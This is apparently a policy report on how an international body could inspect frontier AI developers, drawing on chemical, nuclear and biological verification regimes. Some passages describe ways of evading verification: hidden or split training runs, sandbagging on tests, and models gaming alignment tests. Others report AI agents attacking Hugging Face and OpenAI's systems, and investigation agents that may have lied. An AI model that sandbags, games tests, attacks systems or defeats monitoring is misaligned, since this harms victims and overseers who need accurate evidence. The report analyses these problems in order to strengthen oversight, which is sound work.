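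Supporters of a court point out that companies already have strong international protection for their investments. If an investor wins damages from a government at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the courts of every member state must treat the award as a final judgment of their own. International rulings can therefore be enforceable if states promise in advance to enforce them. More than 150 states, including the United States and China, have made that promise for investors, but they have made no comparable promise for people harmed by companies.

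## Whether an international body can get information from a private company

A promise to enforce international findings is of little use unless somebody can first establish what a company did. The four views of monitoring differ on how hard this would be. Supporters of complaints and publicity think that public records and victims' evidence are often enough, while sceptics expect the host state to keep outsiders away. There is some evidence for both positions, because international bodies have very different powers of access. Some can only request information by letter and cannot compel a reply, while others can enter a uranium plant at two hours' notice.

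### Letters from UN human rights experts

The UN Human Rights Council appoints independent experts, known as special procedures, to monitor a country or a subject such as privacy. *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (Nolan, Leibl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experts are unpaid and are not UN staff. This protects their independence, but many have another job and can only do this work part-time.

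The experts can write to companies as well as governments. UN Special Procedures (2024), a letter from several of them, describes this as a power to intervene directly over alleged human rights abuses. Anyone can prompt a letter by sending the experts credible information. According to ISHR (2026), a Geneva organisation that supports human rights campaigners, people do not need to go to their national courts first, and the country concerned does not need to have joined any particular treaty.

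The experts decide whether to take up the case and usually write jointly with colleagues who cover related subjects. In the letter, they set out the allegations and ask the company to comment and answer specific questions. The company normally has 60 days to respond, after which the UN publishes the letter and any reply in an online database. The UN publishes letters about a general law or policy after 48 hours.

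A patient worried about the Medicare breach could therefore ask the UN's privacy expert to write to OpenAI and ask when its staff first learned of the breach. But no treaty obliges a company to answer, and the UN's experts have no power to enforce anything.

### How often companies answer the experts

In 2024, the experts sent 665 letters to 124 states and 145 other recipients, such as companies, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). Just under half of the letters received a reply that went beyond an acknowledgement.

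Companies seem to answer less often than governments. The UN Human Rights Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025) lists letters to 23 businesses and industry bodies between December 2024 and February 2025. All of them had about 60 days to reply, but by the end of April only six (26%) had done so substantively. Most were banks, oil companies and firms in the gold trade, and none was an AI developer. Governments had answered 56 of 144 letters (39%). The United States had answered none of its ten, while China had answered all four. These rates probably overstate how much the UN experts learned, because a reply can be a flat denial.

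The response was similar in a larger and much more controversial case. In 2025, Francesca Albanese, the UN expert on the Palestinian territories, published a report that accused companies of involvement in Israeli abuses. She used more than 200 submissions to build a database of 1,000 companies and other corporate bodies (UN Human Rights Council, 2025). Middle East Eye reported that 48 of the companies she named had been told of the allegations and that 15 responded to her office, which did not publish their replies. An expert can evidently learn a great deal about companies from other people. But the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese that July. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, gave her letters to American companies as one of the reasons, and a host state that objects to such letters would object much more to inspections.

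The experts have also written to companies that build AI models, but about social media rather than model safety. In April 2024, the holders of eight of the Council's expert positions jointly asked Google how many accounts and posts it had restricted since the war in Gaza began, and why. In the letter, *The UN Working Group on business & human rights requests Google address* (2024), they complained that Google had never answered an earlier letter from December 2022. On 30 December 2025, Mary Lawlor, the expert on human rights defenders, wrote to Meta and to X, which belonged to the AI developer xAI. She asked how they kept automated moderation from wrongly suppressing evidence of abuses. Neither company had replied, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Meta* and the matching page on *X Corp*.

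A company that doesn't answer a UN letter may have nothing to hide. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a meeting between UN experts and technology companies, letters sometimes take a long time to reach the right person. The summary suggested that experts contact companies informally before they write. A large developer could easily avoid such delays by naming someone to deal with UN letters.

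A request from the UN may not be much more likely to get an answer than one from a campaign group. On 5 May 2026, the campaign group Amnesty International asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the military use of their models. Its *Global* (2026) records that OpenAI replied within a week and that Anthropic had not replied by publication. Neither company had any more duty to answer Amnesty than to answer the UN. Companies presumably reply when they think silence would look worse, so they are least likely to reply when the honest answer is damaging.

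### What a body can learn without the company's help

Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA use public information as well as the answers they are given. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency collects it. Software gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts, who each follow a few countries, then correct the labels and discard what they do not need.

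The agency compares this material with what governments report and what its own inspectors find. If a government declares a small research programme but its scientists publish papers on a much larger one, the agency knows what to ask about next.

Krawec thinks a similar public database for AI is highly feasible, because researchers could build one without permission from any government or company. It could combine information on model releases, patents, chip shipments and reported incidents. The database would be cheap and useful, but it would not include test results that a company has never disclosed.

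Krawec is less optimistic about persuading developers to volunteer more information. States sometimes give the IAEA information beyond what their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI developers could publish summaries of their computing use, but they could stop at any time. Krawec rates a third idea, a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, as the least feasible for now because it would require an international body with the power to demand the lists. The chemical industry has worked under such a system since the 1990s.

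### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, therefore has to check private factories that have nothing to do with weapons.

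Every member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make the treaty's rules binding on companies in its territory and set up a national authority. Each year, companies tell the authority which listed chemicals they handled and in what quantities, and the authority passes this on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A plant must declare thiodiglycol if it handles more than one tonne in a year, and the OPCW can inspect the plant if it handles more than ten.

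The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. It inspects plants with the more dangerous chemicals more often, and picks the rest with a computer program that combines chance with factors such as what the OPCW already knows about the plant. No country has to accept more than 20 visits a year to these lower-risk plants. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice to a plant that handles a chemical like thiodiglycol, and five days' notice to lower-risk plants. A company could hide a lot of paperwork in five days, but rebuilding a production line or removing every trace of a nerve agent would be harder.

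At the plant, the inspectors hear a briefing, tour the production areas, and compare the equipment and records with the company's declaration. Managed access protects secrets unrelated to the treaty. During the treaty's most intrusive inspections, for instance, the site can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. If it withholds something the inspectors need, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way.

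OPCW inspectors can test a company's chemical samples for banned substances without learning what else is in its product. They can bring a portable instrument that compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, and set it to show only the matches.

Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements, and the OPCW classifies confidential information at three levels. A commission settles disputes over leaks. Companies still face some risk, because the treaty does not make the OPCW liable if a staff member leaks a secret.

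In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. About 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so the average plant had roughly a one in 20 chance of a visit that year. Inspectors have mostly found errors in declarations. One would expect this if the industry is honest, but also if a cheat would avoid using a declared plant.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend heavily on the host state's own law, as the American case shows. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. If a company refuses to let the inspectors in, the American government has to get a warrant from a judge. The law also adds two restrictions that are not in the treaty. It lets the president refuse any inspection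 that may threaten national security, and it forbids anyone to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress could easily add similar exceptions to a law on AI inspections, and developers that work for the military would probably ask for them.

### The challenge inspection that no state has requested

The convention provides a much stronger power for suspicious sites that a government has not declared. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, public or private. The accused government has no right to refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

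No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one has to accuse another in public, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state can also respond with a request of its own. In October 2021, 45 states chose a milder procedure and put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia disputed the accusation and sent back its own questions.

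The unused power may still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. An AI inspectorate should not have to wait for one government to accuse another. Australia, for example, depends on the United States for its defence, so it might hesitate to demand an inspection of an American company over a breach with minor direct effects. If the inspectorate could choose which companies to inspect, or act on a complaint from a patients' group, Australia would not have to make the demand.

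### How inspectors got into centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants had secrets that were commercially valuable and dangerous. In a centrifuge plant, uranium gas passes through thousands of fast-spinning cylinders that gradually raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. The same machines can produce either, so inspectors need to know how the operator has connected them.

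The operators did not want foreigners to study their centrifuges. Their fear was reasonable, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's standard agreement already let a state ask inspectors to measure the uranium entering and leaving a commercially sensitive part of a plant without looking inside. This works well for detecting missing uranium, but much less well for detecting whether the plant is secretly making bomb-grade material from uranium the operator never declared.

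In 1980, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, which all had centrifuge technology, began working with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to solve the problem. They agreed on a method in 1983 through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

Inspectors do most of their checking outside the centrifuge halls, by weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave the plant. They can also ask to enter the halls without warning, four to twelve times a year at plants of the size common in the 1980s. The operator has to let them in within two hours, which is too little time to dismantle a secret production loop. The inspectors walk along an agreed route, look for suspicious changes in the pipes and can measure the enrichment of the gas inside them. They don't open a centrifuge or learn how it works. In the 1990s,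 the IAEA also began to wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because even microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has made bomb-grade uranium.

The project succeeded partly because competitors accepted the same rules together, so none had to fear being the only one to reveal its secrets. There were also very few plants, and the governments already controlled them tightly. Urenco, which runs the British, Dutch and German plants, is a commercial company, but the British and Dutch governments each own a third of it. A government that owns a company can tell it to cooperate. American AI developers belong to private investors, so their government would need a law or a contract to make them cooperate.

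### What North Korea's refusal showed

North Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams, far less than a bomb requires. But the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium there was.

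In February 1993, the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, which is a visit to places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but never allowed the special inspection. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

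The inspectors had already discovered from samples taken at sites North Korea agreed to show them that its declaration was false. Governments had years of warning, even though they failed to stop the bomb. Sceptics can still fairly cite the case as proof that inspectors cannot get past a determined government. AI inspectors with access to part of a company might similarly notice that its records were inconsistent, without being able to find out why.

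In response to the failure, the IAEA's members approved an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. States can choose whether to accept it, and North Korea never has.

### Why states rejected biological inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have created one. Governments would have declared certain sites, including biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. International staff would have made short visits to randomly selected sites and could have investigated suspected breaches.

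The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. American drug companies had also lobbied against the inspections. The United States opposed further talks on the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

The American objection about cheats was serious. A weapons programme can grow large amounts of bacteria from one small vial in days, in the same kind of tank that a company uses to make a vaccine. There may be no stockpile to find, and its staff can sterilise the tank before a visit. An inspector who finds a dangerous microbe still has to decide what it was for. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make cheating harder and riskier, and that no inspectorate catches everyone.

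Trade secrets were probably only part of the reason. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. The government said the work was defensive and legal, but declaring and explaining it would have been awkward. A government that wants to shield its own work from inspectors has good reason to agree with companies that object to inspections.

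### How much trade secrets matter

The American chemical industry had trade secrets too, yet it supported inspections. Its main association helped work out the rules, took part in trial visits and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. The industry wanted to distance itself from chemical weapons. It also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. It estimated that loss at as much as $600 million a year. Drug companies faced no similar loss if the biological protocol failed.

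This suggests that companies will help to overcome the obstacle of trade secrets when they would lose enough by staying out. Similarly, China let American inspectors see the files of Chinese audit firms after the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. Development banks can also make access a condition of a loan. Frontier AI developers would lose little today by refusing an international inspector. Belfield's chip treaty would put pressure on other governments, but not on the American one.

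The risk of an inspection also depends on what the company needs to keep secret. At a chemical plant, much of the valuable knowledge is about temperatures, catalysts and the order of the steps, and an instrument that reports only banned substances reveals none of it. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living microbe, which an inspector could carry out on a swab. AI developers are closer to drug companies, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

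Developers and everyone else are right to worry about theft, since a stolen model could be as dangerous as Khan's centrifuge designs. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. But an inspector usually doesn't need a copy of the weights, and a few inspectors working on the company's own computers would add little to the risk from employees who already have access.

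### Which conditions AI developers meet

Inspectors got into chemical and enrichment plants when a national law or a government's authority backed them, they had a narrow question to answer and something physical to measure, and everyone had agreed in advance how to protect secrets. The biological protocol lacked most of these conditions, and frontier AI developers meet them only in part.

| Condition | Chemical plants | Enrichment plants | Biological sites | Frontier AI developers |
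|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal backing for international inspectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A narrow question | Is the plant making a banned chemical? | Is uranium missing or too highly enriched? | Difficult, because the purpose of the work matters | Possible for computing use and incidents, difficult for safety |
| Something physical to measure | Chemicals | Uranium | Very little | Chips and electricity, but not what a model can do |
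| Agreed protection for secrets | Yes | Yes | In the draft only | No |

The missing legal backing matters most because everything else depends on it. The EU can demand information from developers that sell there, but that power belongs to its own officials. Türk wrote in his September letter that the few states hosting frontier developers have "a particular obligation" to hold them to account, according to Global Issues. Those states could also give international staff the right to accompany the national regulator, much as national officials escort OPCW inspectors.

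Companies might let inspectors in voluntarily. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed with the proposal that Amodei published in September, which included outside evaluation of models. Some evaluators already test models before release, on terms that the developers largely set. But a company that can choose its inspectors and withdraw its consent is likely to use those powers when inspection is most needed.

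Narrow questions about AI are easier to find than the debate suggests. An inspector could reasonably expect a clear answer to whether a company ran a particular test before it released a model, or when it learned of a breach. These answers would not prove that the model was safe, which is as hard to establish as whether a laboratory means to use its bacteria as a weapon, but they would show whether the company had kept its promises.

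Computing power is the best candidate for physical measurement, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, that each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the operator gets 40% of that speed in practice:

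100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the data centre would take 29 days to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who had counted the chips would know that the company could train at most about one model of that size there a month.

The inspector could then account for computing much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The IAEA takes a plant's itemised list of nuclear material and checks whether everything that went in has come out or is still there. An AI inspector would compare the computing a data centre could have done in a year with what the company said it had used for training, research and customers. A large gap might mean that the company had trained a model in secret. Belfield also describes a check on individual chips, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to a random sample of them. A chip that answers late may be busy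 with an unreported training run.

These accounts would be much less precise than the nuclear ones. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they cannot easily tell whether a chip was used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A developer that serves hundreds of millions of people could hide a fairly large training run within its normal business. The total computing used is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

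Inspectors would also miss undeclared chips. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At around $30,000 each, this would be roughly 5,000 chips, too few to compete with the largest data centres but enough to modify an existing model or run many copies of it. Gomes adds that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some models on home computers. Counting chips in data centres would not detect models run at home.

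There is not yet an agreed way to protect AI companies' secrets during an international inspection, but the methods used at chemical and nuclear plants would transfer fairly well. Suppose an inspector wants to know when OpenAI's staff first learned of the Medicare breach. The company could gather all its internal messages and incident records that mention the portal, black out unrelated passages, and let the inspector read them on one of its own computers. The inspector could pick a few of the blacked-out passages at random for a second, trusted reader to check. She could then compare the dates with the portal's logs and with what Australian officials were told. This would establish when staff knew without revealing anything about how OpenAI trains its agents.

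A dishonest company could delete relevant messages before an inspector arrived, because it controls most of its own digital records. Chemicals and uranium, by contrast, leave traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors would therefore need a law that required developers to keep incident records and punished them for destroying any. The OPCW can similarly rely on national law, since its member states must make companies declare their chemicals long before an inspector visits.

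## What inspectors could verify about AI safety practices

If the United States passed such a law, an international inspector with the right to read a frontier developer's records, question its staff and run tests could settle some questions much better than others. She could estimate from chips and logs how much computing power the company used last year, but nobody, including the company, can yet prove that a frontier model is safe.

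Most of what developers say about safety falls into one of five groups:

| The company's claim | Main evidence | Who controls the evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power it used | Chip counts, electricity use, logs of what the chips ran | The company, its cloud providers and its chip suppliers | The company could use undeclared chips or record a training run as customer traffic |
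| Which tests it ran, and the results | Test logs, raw answers, repeat tests | The company | It could test a different version of the model or publish only its best results |
| That it followed its safety framework | Release checklists, minutes, messages, interviews | The company and its staff | Staff could fill in the paperwork after making the decision |
| That its security and incident reporting work | Access logs, trial break-ins, victims' records | The company, its victims and its cloud providers | The company may not have noticed an incident |
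| That the model is safe | All of the above, plus research on how the model behaves | Mostly the company | Good behaviour in tests may not continue in use |

Because the company controls so much of this evidence, an inspector needs something to compare it with, such as a cloud provider's bills or a former employee's account.

### How much computing power the company used

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Like Belfield, the board notes that data centres are large and that few companies make advanced AI chips, with TSMC alone making about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board adds that chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied, so governments can withhold them from a developer that breaks the rules.

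The brief describes a fairly simple first step in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notification before letting the run start. The rule would cover only very large runs. An inspector would have records from two companies instead of one. This would help less with a developer like Google, which owns its data centres and would be checking itself.

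The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered this scheme technically feasible but listed ways to evade it. Smugglers could divert chips or tamper with them before they reached a data centre, and a developer could rent computing power in a country outside the scheme. Rival governments would also want to examine any monitoring equipment for backdoors.

Hardware might solve some of these problems. Data centre operators could install tamper-detecting power meters and devices that measure traffic between chips. These would show how heavily the chips were used, but not what they were computing. Future chips might be able to prove how a developer had used them, as Belfield's plan envisages. Experts disagreed widely about whether rival states could rely on such chips. The most optimistic thought production could begin within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought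 it was impossible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers the risk that a government with a large budget could hide a training run by splitting it between many sites. A run that needed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could use twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors would have little chance of spotting the right twenty from outside. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking the chips, starting at the fewer than twenty factories that can make them. A private company would find the same scheme much harder, because its own government could punish it and any of its staff could report it.

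They also suggest a way to address a serious weakness of computing accounts, which is that training is hard to tell from ordinary customer use. Engineers could connect 128 chips so that they exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up very little data, but it would be of little use in a large training run, where chips must constantly share results. An inspector could check the cables without reading any of the company's code. However, the company could no longer switch those chips to training when it had few customers.

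### Which tests the company ran

Suppose a company reports that its new model failed a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An inspector could ask for the log of every attempt at the test, including unpublished ones, and then repeat a random sample of the questions. Unless someone had altered the log, the inspector could see from it whether the company had run the test five times and published only the most reassuring score.

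An inspector would also have to make sure she was testing the right model. Developers keep many versions, with different filters and permissions, and even a small change can matter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the model she tested and compare it with the one customers were using. To check a model that the company used only internally, she would first have to know it existed.

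During such a test, the company wants to keep its model secret, and the inspector wants to keep her questions secret because the company could train its next model on them. Some recent chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved and shows each side only the result. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that no customer was using. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubted that the sealed area would withstand every government's spies.

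A genuine test result can still misrepresent what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the testers did not know how to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. To tell these apart, an inspector would need a version of the model without its safety filters, enough time to try different methods, and perhaps access to the model's internal workings. Even then, the inspector could report only that a capable team had tried hard to find the ability and failed.

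### Whether it followed its safety framework

A safety framework usually says who must approve a release and what evidence they need to see. An inspector could check whether the developer followed this process by comparing the dates on the test results, the approval and the release. Interviews would also help, especially if the inspector spoke separately to the people who ran the tests and the people who approved the model.

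This works only if the framework contains a specific promise. A framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks recent talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. An international body could require such claims before it sent inspectors to a laboratory.

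A safety case goes further than a framework because it has to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Scher and Thiergart list four arguments a developer might make: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, safeguards prevent it from causing one, it is capable of causing one but reliably behaves well, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it to be safe.

Under one proposal, the developer would submit its safety case to an international body, along with its plans for training, testing and safeguards. If the body approved the case, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer kept to it. They would repeat parts of the training to see whether it matched the plan, and repeat some of the experiments or check a tamper-proof record of them. They would also need to confirm that the promised safeguards were running on every copy of the model, which is feasible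 only if the copies stay in a few closely guarded data centres. Finally, they would have to rule out that the developer was building another model without a safety case.

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the technology for verifying safety cases without exposing secrets was immature. They thought that if governments needed to verify them soon, inspectors would probably have to read the developer's code. That is a much larger request than reading incident records. A company can black out unrelated parts of an email, but an inspector cannot tell what a program does if half of it is missing. The code also shows how the company trains its models, which competitors would like to know. Governments could limit the risk by letting only a few inspectors read the code, on the company's premises, and by barring them from working for a rival for some years.

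A developer might follow an approved safety case exactly and still release a dangerous model if the argument in the safety case is flawed. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this, and they focus most of their analysis on the size of training runs because they consider the science of AI safety too underdeveloped for anyone to know what a good safety case looks like.

### Whether security and incident reporting work

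Inspectors can test a company's security directly by hiring experts to try to break in. The tests should cover the systems that store and train models as well as the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its product well but leave its model weights exposed, and that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers. A successful break-in would be a clear finding, but if the experts failed after two weeks, a foreign intelligence agency with two years might still succeed.

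Incident reports are harder to check, because a company can leave something out by mistake. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. An inspector reading OpenAI's incident reports during that week would have found nothing about the attack, even if the reports were honest. The first accounts also suggested that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but an outside review put the number at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

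Inspectors would need the raw records of what AI agents did as well as the company's summary. They could also stage a harmless breach without warning most of the staff, then measure how long the company took to notice, record and report it. That would show much more about whether the company's system for handling incidents worked than reading its policy would.

Employees may notice things that are not in the logs. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for a wide range of claims. But employees can report only what they know, and developers often restrict information about their most sensitive projects to small teams.

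### Whether the model is safe

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thought that inspectors could check, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer used, where its training data came from and whether it followed its declared testing procedures. It did not say the same about what goes on inside a model. Even developers find many of a model's properties difficult to verify, and methods for studying its inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince an outsider.

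Tests of behaviour have a related problem. Developers report how their models do on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects a well-behaved model or one that learned in training what such tests reward. An inspector could report that a company ran the tests it promised and that her own tests found no serious problem, but she would not have enough evidence to call the model safe.

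Better AI could make verification harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments are designing checks for a world without AI systems as good as human experts. A company or state with thousands of such systems could use them to try to defeat the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could use AI too, but they cannot quickly replace security features built into millions of chips.

### What nuclear inspectors' tools could add

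Krawec took 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an equivalent of each in two areas, model development and the use of computing power. She then considered how complex each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and whether they could do so within about a year.

She rated the public database, the voluntary reports and the hardware lists for feasibility, not for how much an inspector would learn from them. The hardware lists rated lowest, but they would reveal more about what happens inside a company than the database would. The study is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tried the full set of tools on an AI developer.

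The IAEA's practice of comparing its sources may be the most useful one to borrow, because a false declaration then has to pass two independent checks. Krawec recommends the same for AI. For example, if a company said it had trained only one large model that year, an inspector could compare this with her own measurements at the data centre and with the company's job advertisements, research papers and chip purchases.

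Krawec adds that verification needs formal standards to check against, which AI does not yet have. She suggests that an existing international organisation start a research programme on verification, perhaps through the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. Such a programme would be easier to agree on than an agency with inspectors.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a company "passed an audit" needs to know how closely the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. They designed the levels mainly for private auditors, but an international inspectorate could use them too.

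| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Practices that differ from the documents, hidden models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
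| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, any system or decision, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several organisations |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced visits and tests of the hardware, by several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

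The main change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, auditors can catch carelessness, missing safeguards and, at AAL-2, a company that publishes only its favourable results, but they have to assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can examine anything that worries them and could detect most large training runs that a company tried to hide.

Governments that do not trust each other would probably need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" and suggest might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, however, they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain. An international inspectorate that opened today could therefore help find honest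 mistakes and poor practice, but it could not yet give a state much confidence about a rival's laboratories.

The estimated costs are small for a frontier developer, and finding enough qualified people would be harder than paying them. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason for some caution about the benefits they expect from audits. However, they are frank about what each level cannot detect.

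They also specify that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. The Dutch NCP did something similar with Pluspetrol. This approach would work better in an audit, where everyone knows in advance what the company has to show at each level.

### What outside evaluators get today

Government institutes mostly test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025, the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using,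 and OpenAI fixed them. But the agreements gave the institutes no power to stop a release, and a company could end its cooperation.

METR, a donation-funded American nonprofit, has had deeper access to AI companies than most evaluators, and one of its reviews comes close to checking a safety case. In February 2026, Anthropic published an argument about the risk of catastrophe if its models took over research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

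After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, its planned fixes, or a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's systems. The team read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had sent each other. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions,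 except where the report noted it.

The visit was meant to last two days. After the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. This cooperation greatly improved the investigation, but OpenAI was free to refuse it.

The team had far more material than three people could read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. An international inspectorate would face the same problem and would be wise to use models from more than one developer.

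METR did not accept payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which gave it a reason to be careful about offending the company. It also wrote that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on developers' invitations.

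Outside evaluators' access widened again that autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

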